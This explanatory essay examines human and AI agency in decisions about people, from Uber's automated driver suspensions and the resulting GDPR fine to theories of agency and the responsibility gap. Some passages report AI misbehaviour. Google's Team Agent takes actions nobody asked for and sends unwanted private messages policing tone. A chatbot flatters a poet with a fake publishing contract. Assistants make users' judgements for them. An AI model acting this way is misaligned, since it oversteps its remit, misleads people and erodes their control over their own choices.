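# Human agency and AI agency in decisions about people

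## What does it mean to be the object of an algorithmic decision?

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person that software makes or helps someone make. Banks use such software to judge loan applications. American courts use it to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and Canadian immigration officials have used it since 2014 to help assess some immigrant and visitor applications. The software may be a short checklist or a neural network, which learns patterns from a large set of past cases.

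Most work on human control of AI is about the people who use it to help them make decisions. The decision subject is the person a decision is about, who bears its effects. Those effects are sometimes trivial, as when a shop's website picks an advertisement. A decision is consequential when it has legal or similarly serious effects, such as dismissal, refusal of credit or loss of a benefit.

### The Uber deactivations

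Between 2018 and 2022, the ride-hailing company Uber used software to track how its European drivers drove and how passengers rated them. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026), the software flagged drivers for suspected fraud if they took a seemingly needless detour that raised the fare, or seemed to accept trips without intending to complete them. It also flagged drivers whose ratings fell below a set level.

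The next steps were automatic, according to the Dutch data protection authority, which investigated the case. Suspected fraud or low ratings led to a temporary block on the driver's account, and if the low ratings persisted, the block became permanent. During a block, the driver earned nothing through Uber. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French authority, CNIL, which worked with the Dutch on the case, wrote of a "complete absence of human intervention" in the process.

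According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the Dutch regulator found that Uber had not properly informed drivers that software was making such decisions. In the regulator's view, merely telling drivers that their account is closed does not meet the duty to inform. Its earlier decision, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023), had already criticised Uber for giving drivers its guidance notes only in English.

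The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority on behalf of a group of drivers, 171 according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026). The complaint passed to the Dutch regulator because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The regulator fined Uber €10 million in 2023 over its information to drivers and €290 million in 2024 over transfers of their data to the United States. In August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000 for the deactivations themselves, under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. With some exceptions, Article 22 forbids decisions with serious effects that are based only on automated processing. Sterling ranks the fine as the second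 largest yet under the GDPR. PPC Land calculates that it is about 1.85 per cent of Uber's 2025 turnover; the maximum is 4 per cent.

Uber called the fine disproportionate. It told Sterling that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that its policies included human review and a way for drivers to dispute a suspension. In the reply Sterling reports, Uber did not deny that software alone imposed the brief suspensions. Uber also said that few drivers were affected, and that 126 in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year of the period and excludes drivers whom the software suspended on suspicion of fraud, so it is a poor guide to how many people lost earnings. The regulator has not published its own count.

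Uber has appealed, but there seems to be no ruling yet. On 8 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board noted that there was no final judicial decision, and a law firm's commentary of 4 November, Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), mentions the appeal but no ruling. The regulator's findings could therefore still be corrected. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40 per cent of the total value of announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge. Both sides agree that the practice has ended. According to Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, Uber complains, among other things, that the fine punishes practices it had already changed.

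### What the Amsterdam courts had already heard

Drivers had been fighting the same practice in court for years. The App Drivers & Couriers Union, a British union, said it had seen more than 1,000 cases since 2018 in which drivers claimed that Uber had wrongly accused them of fraud and immediately closed their accounts. Ropes & Gray's *Uber challenged over alleged use of automated decision making* reports this figure, which is one side's count of allegations, along with Uber's reply that a specialist team manually reviewed every case before deactivating an account. One of the drivers, Abdifatah Abdalla from London, said in Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process* that Uber accused him of sharing his account after the app detected two attempts to sign in, and that it offered no evidence.

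In April 2021 the District Court of Amsterdam ordered Uber to reinstate five British drivers and one Dutch driver (Butler, 2021, *Court tells Uber to reinstate five UK drivers sacked by automated process*). The court treated the dismissals as solely automated decisions, annulled them, and gave Uber a week to restore the accounts. *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021) reproduces the key paragraphs. It was a default judgment because Uber had put up no defence, so the court never tested the company's account of what its staff did.

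A separate case, over the dismissal of drivers in the United Kingdom and Portugal, did test it. Uber argued that human teams had reviewed the fraud flags. The district court accepted this in March 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in April 2023 that the human involvement had been little more than symbolic. Uber then had to explain to the drivers how it had used automation, but it resisted, arguing that a fuller explanation would expose trade secrets. In October 2023 the district court ordered it to pay two drivers €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

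Two courts heard the same company describe the same kind of review and disagreed about whether it counted. The answer depends largely on what the reviewer can see and change.

### Who is who

The driver in these cases is the decision subject. Uber is the deployer, the organisation that uses a system to make or support decisions. It is also the developer, the party that builds the system, though the deployer and developer are often different firms. A bank that buys credit scores from an agency deploys a system it did not build, and its staff may be unable to explain the score to a rejected applicant. The reviewer is the human who makes, checks or can overturn a decision after seeing a system's output. The parties have been arguing since 2020 about whether Uber's process had more than a nominal reviewer.

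Passengers don't fit neatly into any of these roles. A passenger who gives a driver three stars after a ride supplies data that may later lead the platform to close the driver's account, but the passenger probably doesn't know what the rating threshold is or that there is one.

Drivers are also users of the software. They find and accept trips through the app, and the same software may use what they do there to judge them. In a collective claim against Uber, set out in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, the Dutch foundation WIE International alleges that software alone decides which driver gets each trip and how much the driver earns for it, and that both are unlawful automated decisions. No court has upheld these allegations. If they are right, a driver becomes the object of a new decision every time a trip comes up, and deactivation is only the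 most visible of these decisions.

This double position is common outside ride-hailing. A nurse who consults a triage tool is its user. If the hospital logs how often she departs from its advice and raises this at her annual review, she is also its object. Asking whether "the user" controls a system therefore overlooks her position as its object.

### Where software enters a decision

In a decision, software can be used to define a category, score a case against it, recommend an action, decide on the action, or carry it out.

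Before the driver set out, somebody had to define an "unnecessary detour" by choosing which data would indicate one and how many extra minutes were too many. Scoring compares her trip with that definition and produces a number or a flag. A recommendation then proposes an action based on the flag, such as a suspension. Someone or something decides to suspend her, and the app executes that decision when it stops offering her trips.

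People are involved somewhere in almost any such process. Staff at the company presumably chose the rating threshold and wrote the rule that a certain flag leads to a block. But the Dutch regulator found that nobody had assessed the individual driver's case before the block took effect, and this is what makes a decision automated. Decision support gives a score, ranking or recommendation to a human who formally decides. The distinction does not depend on how complex the software is. A one-line rule that closes every account below a certain rating makes automated decisions, and a complex neural network is decision support if a caseworker receives its output and makes the decision.

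A caseworker who approves every flag within seconds is deciding only formally. In the regulator's view, as Mondaq summarises it, human review has to be effective and capable of changing the outcome. Even a careful reviewer depends on what the earlier stages pass on. If the screen shows "fraud: detour" and no traffic report, she can't tell that the bridge was closed. The mistake was already in the definition, which took no account of closed roads, and she will not catch it unless she can check the information behind the flag or ask the driver.

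The timing of human review also matters. Mills & Reeve conclude from the case that a human should remain available to step in when someone feels that the automation has treated them unfairly. Monique Verdier, the regulator's deputy chair, went further in a statement quoted by PPC Land, saying that a human being should have looked at these decisions first. If review comes only after the decision, the driver loses income while she waits for someone to read her objection.

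In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, set out a scale of ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the human does everything. At higher levels, the computer lists options, then suggests one, then carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion. At level seven, the computer acts and then informs the human, and at level ten it acts without regard to the human. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the idea by proposing that a system can sit at different levels for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

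According to the regulator, Uber's process sat at level seven or above on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. But the human in that scale is the operator, the person at the controls. The scale has no place for a person whom the action is about, which is reasonable for a submersible collecting objects from the seabed. A driver told that her account is closed is not the human whom the computer "informs" at level seven, because she was never at the controls. Moving a process down the scale gives a member of Uber's staff more to do, but it helps the driver only if that person will listen to her.

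### Agency, and two ways of losing it

Agency in the ordinary sense is the capacity to form aims, act on them for reasons, and revise them. The driver wants to earn her rent by Friday. She takes the long way because the bridge is closed, and if the traffic gets worse she may give up and go home. She clearly has this capacity, but philosophers dispute whether any machine does.

People who act for reasons can also be asked for them. They can explain themselves and admit or deny a fault, and their answer may change the mind of whoever asked. This ability to answer back is easy to overlook because people use it so often in ordinary life. A dispatcher who suspected a driver of padding the fare, for example, would probably call her. The log of her route records the detour but not the problem at the bridge that caused it. If her account is closed before anyone asks her, her reasons play no part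 in the result, however good they were.

Losing control of one's own choices is a different complaint from being subject to someone else's decision. A driver who follows the app's directions until she can no longer find her way without them has given up some of her own judgement, and so has a manager who stops reading applications because the ranking is usually right. The second complaint concerns choices that were never the subject's to make. Uber has to be able to remove fraudulent drivers, and as Mills & Reeve remark, people in any job expect consequences for poor performance or suspected fraud. Teachers and judges decide about other people all day, and this alone does not injure anyone's agency. A driver facing removal can reasonably ask to know the rule beforehand and the evidence afterwards, and to have her answer heard by someone who can reverse the decision.

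The remedies differ accordingly. An off switch, or the freedom to ignore a suggestion, helps a person who is losing control over their own choices. It doesn't help the driver whose account was closed, because she has no suggestion to ignore. She needs some power over a decision that belongs to another party, and that party has to grant it, voluntarily or by court order.

In practice, one loss can lead to the other. A driver who knows she can lose her account for taking detours, but not how the software distinguishes needless detours from sensible ones, has good reason to sit in the traffic by the bridge with the meter running. If she does, her passenger gets home late, and she has changed her aims to fit a guess about someone else's rule, though no one ordered her to.

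## What changes when an AI system becomes a partner?

The driver waiting by the bridge changed her aims to suit software she never talked with. But companies now sell AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps towards a goal with little human direction, as "teammates" that take part in group chats. Someone who works with such an agent every day may let it influence her aims as well as how she pursues them. Engineers were arguing about whether to build such machines long before they could build them.

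### Colleague or tool

In 1960 the American psychologist J.C.R. Licklider proposed a "man-computer symbiosis". Computers at the time could only work through problems that somebody had already formulated, and Licklider wanted them to help earlier, while a person is still finding out by trial and error what the problem is. He thought this would require people to think with a computer as they think with a colleague whose skills supplement their own. Under his proposal, humans would still set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while the machine did the routine work in between.

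Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart set out a rival programme, "augmenting human intellect". He treated a person and her language, methods, training and equipment, including the computer, as one system, and wanted to improve all the parts together. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces today's dispute over "teammates" back to these two texts, and treats the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman as Engelbart's most forceful heir.

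Shneiderman wants designers to stop talking about intelligent teammates and build "supertools". His best argument is that a machine can do more without leaving its user with less control. A digital camera senses the light and steadies the image automatically, yet the photographer still controls the picture in fine detail. If automation and control can increase together, people can have a powerful machine without treating it as a colleague. Treating the machine as a tool also makes responsibility clearer. The photographer alone is blamed for a bad photograph, but when a machine counts as a member of a team, people can easily argue about which member made the mistake.

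Whether developers think of an AI system as a partner or a tool affects what they build. According to Tong, developers who think they are building a partner may favour autonomy, fluent conversation and mutual adaptation, while those who think they are building a tool will favour human control and explanation. Licklider's case for partnership seems strongest when nobody can specify the task in advance, and Shneiderman's case for tools seems strongest when a mistake hurts somebody. Decisions about people often have both features. A caseworker may not know at the outset what a family needs, and someone has to answer for what she decides.

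### What a partner would have to do

Researchers in human-AI teaming, the field that took up Licklider's idea, use the word "team" loosely. According to *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), it may refer to one person taking AI advice, a classroom, a clinical workflow or a governance process. In the US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an AI system can be a team member if it takes on roles and responsibilities and can work interdependently, a fairly low bar that an aircraft's autopilot might meet.

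*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) sets further requirements for partnership. Partners in a task need common ground, which means shared knowledge and assumptions. They also need to predict each other's actions and redirect each other when conditions change. Over many tasks, they build a shared history. A sense of being a team also requires joint commitment, in which each partner supports the other's part and sets aside conflicting personal aims. The human has to see the machine as pursuing goals, though whether it must really do so is a question about agency itself.

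These accounts suggest that an AI partner takes the initiative, remembers across tasks, shares goals with the people it works with, and adjusts to them as they adjust to it.

Many experiments described as studies of human-AI teams have tested something simpler than partnership. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) searched three databases for work from before April 2025 and analysed 53 papers reporting 54 experimental studies of human-AI teams. They sorted the studies by how members depend on each other, whether their roles are interchangeable, who leads, and how information flows. The largest group, 18 studies or 34 per cent by their count, paired one human with one "AI assistant". In a typical case, the AI provides decision support by suggesting what a photograph shows, such as a church or a breed of dog, and the person considers the suggestion and gives the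 final answer.

In six more studies, the pair went back and forth with one member in charge. Across all the studies, the AI advised others in 32 and managed others in two. Games were the most common setting. One of the two authors assigned all the labels alone, so another reader might group a few studies differently. But the studies vary enough to support the authors' main warning that a finding about one type of team is unlikely to transfer to a very different type. For example, a benefits office can learn very little from an experiment on scoring goals with an AI in a video game.

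### An agent in the group chat

In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied a system closer to Licklider's colleague. Developers at a large technology company put the system, Team Agent, into the chats, documents and bug trackers of more than 20 teams, where it produced over 11,000 responses in five months. In June and July 2026 the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of these teams, for about 45 minutes each, and looked for common themes. Of the 17, eleven were software engineers and eight had used the agent for a month or less.

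All the authors work at Google, and some built the agent, though the developers did not see the raw interviews. The researchers sought out both admirers and critics, so their study can show what kinds of reaction occur but not how common each is.

Team Agent showed initiative by filing bugs after reading a discussion, scheduling meetings that nobody had asked for, and sending people private messages. Its memory was less reliable. Each team's copy kept a memory of that team, but it cited abandoned notes as if they were current. When one participant told it to respond less, it agreed, but the participant had no idea where in its memory it had recorded the change.

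The agent is harder to credit with shared goals. It worked on the team's tasks, but it tagged a vice-president in 16 separate engineering bugs and wrote up loose brainstorming as documents that no one opened. One morning, developers found many comments that flagged differences between versions of a document as errors. Joint commitment would also require the agent to put aside competing aims, and it had none. People in the interviews seem to have done most of the mutual adjustment, by moving sensitive conversations elsewhere, confining the agent to low-stakes jobs, or learning to ignore it.

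So the agent was most like a partner in taking initiative, and Qadri and colleagues attribute both its greatest successes and its worst failures to that initiative.

Participants disagreed about the agent's place in the hierarchy. One compared it to an intern taking instructions from nine people. Others mentally demoted it to a "failing apprentice" or a "talkative intern". Some resented being told what to do by it, and one said that feedback on a person's behaviour was "a manager thing". But a manager could imagine welcoming a correction from the agent when no colleague dared to offer one, and another participant wanted it to push back more. Several thought an agent should earn its freedom to act as a junior employee does, by first doing easy tasks well.

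Each team member had signed a consent agreement before the agent joined, but one said the agent was "thrust upon us", and another could not remember anyone on the team accepting private messages from it. People may have little choice about signing when the rest of the team, or a manager, has already decided.

People said the agent also changed how they talked to each other. It found a design document that had been lost in the chat for a month, and it nudged two people who were monopolising a 1,500-person channel to move to a side thread. But it also sent private messages about tone, including one objecting to a sarcastic joke. One participant likened it to "big brother", and another felt a need to sound positive all the time. Some retreated to chats without the agent, in one case to discuss hiring. One described a bystander effect in which colleagues saw the agent react to a request for help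 and wrongly assumed that someone was dealing with it.

Qadri and colleagues did not measure whether communication changed, but other work also suggests that it does. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), an experiment, teams with an AI member communicated less often and more briefly than all-human teams, and the AI talked more than its human teammates. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024) conclude in *AI-teaming*, a review of the field, that adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination, communication and trust. Some of the reduction in communication may be harmless because, as *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) points out, people don't have to build rapport with an AI partner or patch up a quarrel with it. That doesn't explain why colleagues would move a conversation about hiring to where the agent can't see it.

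Qadri and colleagues reject both "teammate" and "tool" as labels. "Teammate" wrongly implies that the agent has a stake in the relationship, such as a reputation to lose. "Tool" implies that a human starts each action and sets its limits, but Team Agent, unlike Shneiderman's camera, started actions itself. Shneiderman could answer that this is a good reason to stop agents from acting unprompted. The researchers' own advice partly supports him. They say teams should restrict an agent tightly at first, expand its powers gradually, and have a simple way to undo its actions.

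### How a partner can shape aims

A machine that helps formulate a problem also helps decide the goal, which Licklider left to humans. Suppose a woman asks an assistant how to get a better job, and it produces a ranked list of training courses. She may choose freely from the list and never consider that she wanted shorter hours.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, builds a larger argument on cases like this. He starts from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's account of "big decisions", which change the person who makes them, are hard to reverse, and leave behind another life she could have lived. A person opts, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, when she confronts such a decision and takes it up as her own. She can also enter a new life by converting, when something overrides her agency and moves her to a new outlook, or by drifting, when she takes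 many small steps without noticing that she is committing herself.

According to Ji, a person opts only if she understands which futures are opening and which are closing, and can question the terms on which they appear. An AI system can rank the paths and recommend one before she has worked out what she values. If she accepts the recommendation, it looks to her and everyone else as if she has opted, when in fact she has drifted or converted. Predictions make this worse because they make an open question look settled. A system can estimate her chance of getting into medical school, but no data can settle what becoming a doctor would mean to her.

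His most striking case is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. A chatbot praised them for months, then promised him a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance and named a place to sign it. When nobody came, he printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

All advice shapes options. Parents and teachers steer young people all the time, usually without listing the alternatives, and few would say that this destroys their agency. Ji accepts that outside influence is unavoidable, but he fears that AI can compress influences that were slow, scattered and still open to revision into a single quick path, which feels like a person's own idea before she has had time to test it.

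This answer is only partly convincing. A domineering father can also narrow his daughter's choices. A student who asks an assistant for objections to her plan may hear of more alternatives than her family would mention. Ji does not measure how often AI advice narrows people's choices. Another of his examples, a student who picks computer science just before AI disrupts entry-level programming work, has more to do with the labour market than with advice.

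The argument works better as a comparison between advisers. Someone with several advisers who disagree can notice when one of them treats a question as settled too early, but someone whose only confidant is a chatbot probably can't. Ji rightly worries most about people with few trusted guides and little room for error. They also have the most to gain from cheap advice, so his argument supports showing them alternatives more than it supports limiting their access to assistants.

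The reply also applies only to advice, which a person may ignore. Ji's case is much stronger when a university uses a score as a proxy for merit, or a welfare agency uses predicted cost as a proxy for need, because the applicant cannot ignore a number that helps determine which options she has.

He proposes three duties. Systems should disclose what they cannot determine and which values are built into their guidance. Guidance should suit people's circumstances, including their ability to absorb a mistake. Institutions should keep records of the assumptions behind recommendations and offer people a way to recover when a recommended path fails them. Under that last duty, the guard could have asked for such help when he got to Hangzhou.

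### How often people hand over their judgement

Ji gives no figures, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues do in *Who's in Charge?* (2026). They used software to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where both lead authors work. They looked for conversations in which Claude might leave a user with false beliefs, make her value judgements for her, or take over actions that ought to express her own values.

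Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. The risks were concentrated in non-technical areas such as relationships and health. Some users asked 50 to 100 times in a conversation what to write to a romantic interest. They seemed to send the replies almost word for word, including the emojis, and to follow the assistant's advice on how many hours to wait. Others called the assistant "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Some who had sent messages drafted by the assistant later regretted it and said the words weren't their own.

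Among the conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of approving ratings than the baseline. These riskier conversations also became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The authors do not know why, and the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. The higher approval is more troubling than the increase, because developers train assistants on human preferences and may therefore reward the behaviour that takes judgement away from users.

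These figures mostly concern potential harm, since the researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person did next. They also looked at one conversation at a time, but a person could drift a long way in many small steps, perhaps over months, without any single conversation looking severe.

Sharma and colleagues also use a narrower standard than Ji. They count deferring to an assistant as disempowerment only if it distorts a person's beliefs or leads her to judge or act against her own values. They don't count losing a skill by itself, and give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. By this standard, a driver who cannot find her way without a navigation app may be no less in charge of her life, though she does depend on the company that runs the app.

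Some of the people discussed in these conversations took no part in them. The assistant had heard only the user's side, but it sometimes called these people "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship.

### Whose partner?

Research on human-AI teaming mostly leaves out the person being decided about. In one experiment in Hughes and Habli's collection, a human and an AI checked faces at the entrance to a restricted building. The human and the AI were the team, so anyone they turned away was outside it, and better teamwork would not have given that person a way to object. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* proposes asking who acts, who has authority and who sees the AI's output in any such arrangement. In the face-checking experiment, none of these was the person seeking entry.

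A benefits caseworker might work with an AI agent that remembers every file and suggests which claims to stop. Over the months she learns to predict it, and she can tell it to look again. By the standards of Attig and colleagues, it may become quite a good partner to her. The claimant can't see what the agent remembers about her or ask it to reconsider, and it has no commitment to her, so for her it is an authority she cannot answer. A closer partnership could make matters worse for the claimant, because the caseworker may come to the interview with a view she formed in a conversation the claimant never saw.

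One person Qadri and colleagues interviewed said that Team Agent had found a fault in a way no human would have tried. An agent with that kind of initiative might help a claimant by noticing that a payslip missing from the claim is already in another file. Whether it looks for the payslip or only for signs of fraud depends largely on what the agency has asked it to do.

Calling the system a tool would not help the claimant either. The photographer controls the camera, and the person in the picture has no control over it. Ji's central question about any such decision is whether the person being judged can still understand, question and reshape it.

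The claimant could get an AI assistant of her own. It might explain the agency's letter and draft a good objection, but the agency would still decide whether anyone read the objection.

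## Is an AI system an agent, and who answers for its decisions?

Suppose the caseworker approves her AI agent's suggestion to stop a claim, and the claimant turns out to have done nothing wrong. When the claimant asks who made the mistake, the agency might name the caseworker, the firm that built the agent, or the agent itself. The last answer sounds natural because the system is called an "agent", but that word can mean three different things: that the system pursues goals, that it can be held responsible, or that it has authority over people.

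### What counts as an agent

The standard theory of agency goes back to the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who wrote about intentional action in 1957 and 1963. In Davidson's version, a person acts when a desire and a belief give her a reason to do something and cause her to do it. A claimant walks to the benefits office because she wants to hand in a payslip and believes the office is open. If she slips on the steps, her fall is something that happens to her.

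By this account, software that stops claims is an agent only if it has something like beliefs and desires. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) points out that AI agents are not known to have mental states of the traditional kind, and infers that they lack the basic features of genuine agency. That inference is a little hasty, since philosophers disagree about what a belief is. Some think that to have a belief is to be disposed to act in certain ways, and others think it requires certain internal representations. According to *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025), some AI systems could have beliefs on either view. So it is unclear whether a current AI agent counts as an agent under the standard theory until someone settles what beliefs are.

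Daniel Dennett tried to make that question easier by distinguishing three ways to predict what a thing will do. We can use physics, assume that it will work as its designer intended, or take the "intentional stance", which means treating it as a rational being with beliefs and desires and working out what such a being would do. A person playing chess against a computer takes this stance when she expects it to protect its queen. For Dennett, if the stance reliably predicts a system's behaviour, there is no further fact about whether the system really has beliefs.

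A current AI agent passes this test fairly easily. A caseworker can predict that it will ask for bank statements by assuming it is "trying" to check a claimant's income. But Dennett accepted that a thermostat also passes in a minimal way, so passing does little to show how much a system resembles a person. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) also does not require human-like mental states for agency, and gives the example of a robot that crosses a room without a person's beliefs about the room.

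In 2004 Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed three criteria for agency that do not mention minds. As *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) summarises them, an artificial agent affects its surroundings and responds to them (interactivity), works without direct outside control (autonomy), and learns from past interactions (adaptability). An AI agent that reads files, requests documents and drafts letters is clearly interactive, and it is autonomous as long as nobody steps in. Whether it is adaptable depends on how it is built. Many agents run on a model that stays fixed after training, and these learn from one claim to the next only if they keep some record of earlier cases.

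The criteria do not require an agent to have a goal, which seems a strange omission if agents try to achieve things. Leonard Dung's "agency profile" includes goal-directedness and treats agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) uses the profile to discuss medical systems and finds that they vary in how much they do without supervision. Some systems sold as agents may be used much like ordinary decision support, so a hospital or benefits office can't tell from the label "agent" how much a system will do by itself.

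Floridi has since described AI as agency without intelligence. He means that engineers have separated the ability to act successfully from the understanding a person would need for the same task. This description fits the benefits agent rather well, because it may find an unreported payment in seconds without understanding how a month without rent money affects a family.

Christian List compares AI systems with organisations. He argues that a firm can have aims and views of its own, which may differ from those of its members. For example, a board of three might agree to build a factory only if demand is growing and the site is safe. One director believes both, another believes only that demand is growing, and the third believes only that the site is safe. If the board votes on each condition separately, both pass and it builds the factory, although two of the three directors would have rejected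 it. If a firm can be an agent without a brain, List sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not be one. Current AI agents may well have aims in the same sense as firms do, but they lack most of what lets people hold a firm to account, such as money, officers and a legal duty to appear in court.

### The sceptics' case

*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) denies that AI systems have agency in any meaningful sense. It argues that agency requires an intention of one's own, a conscious decision, the possibility of having done otherwise, and ultimately responsibility. AI systems, it argues, are deterministic and get their purposes from outside. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question because its developers built in some randomness.

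The point about determinism is weak. Many philosophers think that people can act freely even if earlier causes fully explain what they do. If they are right, determinism alone can't disqualify a machine from being an agent. The point about outside purposes is better, but it proves less than it seems to, because employees also get many of their goals from someone else. Unlike such a machine, though, an employee can ask whether a goal is worth pursuing and resign if it isn't. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a common view among philosophers that an artificial system lacks agency until it can deliberate about goals it has set for itself. Google's Team Agent often acted unprompted, but it was choosing steps towards goals its developers had given it.

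Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. In her view, they lack the mental states that agency requires, in particular the intention to act, but they aren't neutral objects like stones because their designers have built purposes into them. A program that closes the account of every driver below a certain rating carries out somebody's purpose even when that person is absent. Johnson concluded that anyone who judges what a system does must look at its designers and users as well as the system.

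The sceptics' most practical argument, made in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, is that the word "agent" draws attention away from the companies and authorities that buy these systems and use them for their own ends. In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) call this "moral outsourcing", in which developers and deployers credit the software with agency and then let it take the blame. This is a good reason to be careful with the word, but it doesn't show that AI systems aren't agents. A system could pursue goals in Dennett's sense even if its owner used that fact as an excuse.

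### Goals, responsibility and authority

Pursuing a goal is not enough to make something responsible for what it does. A dog that steals a sausage from the table is pursuing a goal, and its owner may scold it, but nobody thinks the dog is morally responsible for the theft. Even Floridi and Sanders, who called some artificial systems moral agents, did not think such a system was responsible in the way a person is. They said only that it could be the source of good or evil and that people could correct it or switch it off.

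People who hold someone responsible usually expect her to explain her intentions and beliefs, or think she deserves reactions such as resentment or gratitude. A current AI agent can produce an explanation on request, but the explanation may not describe what led to the result, and resentment means nothing to the agent. Trufanova (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Responsibility as the Key Issues of the AI Application*, argues that only a subject who acts on her own reasoning and free will can be responsible, and that fluent language misleads people into seeing such a subject in the software. List thinks an AI system could in principle become a responsible agent, as some firms are, but he would have regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they work as moral agents or somebody else has taken on the liability. It's doubtful that any current system meets the first condition,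 so in practice a claimant would have to turn to a person or an organisation under his proposal too.

Authority is separate from both agency and responsibility. A welfare officer may stop a payment because a statute gives her department that power and the department has appointed her to use it. A retired officer who knows the rules better still pursues goals and is responsible for what she does, but she can't stop the payment because she has no authority over the claimant. So even proof that an AI agent is as capable and responsible as any human would not show that it has the authority to make decisions about people.

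Software can gain influence over people without this kind of appointment. Karpova (2025), in *Algorithmic Authority and Moral Responsibility*, writes that people defer to algorithms because they seem efficient and accurate, and because they work on a large scale. None of this makes the algorithms legitimate. A system can have this power without having goals. The rating threshold that closed drivers' accounts was a number, which would not be an agent under any theory of agency.

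### The responsibility gap

If the system can't answer for a bad decision, it seems obvious that some person must. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that sometimes nobody can. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it follows, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict what it will do.
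3. Often nobody can supervise such a machine, because it works too fast, has information that the operator lacks, or replaces an expert who isn't available.
4. So for some of the harm these machines cause, no human had enough control to be justly held responsible.
5. The machine can't be held responsible either.
6. So for some of this harm, nobody can justly be held responsible.

Matthias's argument depends on the fifth premise, though he does not state it outright. He adds that society can't simply give up such machines, because ordinary programs can't do the same work.

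He starts with how people normally divide responsibility for a machine. The operating manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Learning machines don't fit this arrangement because no manual can list what they will do. One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. Errors like this are unavoidable in a system that learns by trial and error.

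Another example, closer to decisions about people, is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from images of cells in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. Its makers designed it to almost never miss a cancer, which means it sometimes diagnoses cancer in healthy patients. Matthias thinks the programmer can't justly be blamed for these errors, since he did the best he could and users know the program's limits.

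But somebody chose to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers. That choice may well have been right, but the person who made it can still be asked to defend it. The clinic can also be asked to defend what it decided to tell patients after a positive result. A benefits agency makes a similar choice when it sets how suspicious a claim must look before the software flags it. The agency can know beforehand that the software will flag some innocent claimants, even though nobody can predict which ones.

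Matthias rejects this reply in a footnote, because a statistic such as "97 per cent of lifts work well" doesn't rule out errors. That is true, but people are often responsible for risks whose victims they couldn't have named, such as the risk of hitting a child when speeding past a school.

The second premise also fits some current systems badly. Matthias was most worried about machines that go on learning after delivery. A bank that uses a fixed scoring model can test it on thousands of past cases before using it on anyone. The model may still be opaque, which Matthias also stressed, but the bank has more control over it than the owner has over the lift in his example. His argument is stronger for AI agents that build up memories and act on them.

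Matthias says that he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility as one, including liability, the duty to pay for harm. His first premise therefore combines blame and liability, which the law separates. It may be unjust to blame a person for something she couldn't control, but strict liability can require a firm to pay for the damage its product causes even if nobody at the firm was careless. So a wrongly accused claimant might get her money back and an explanation even if Matthias's argument is sound and no one deserves blame.

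### Denying the gap, and filling it

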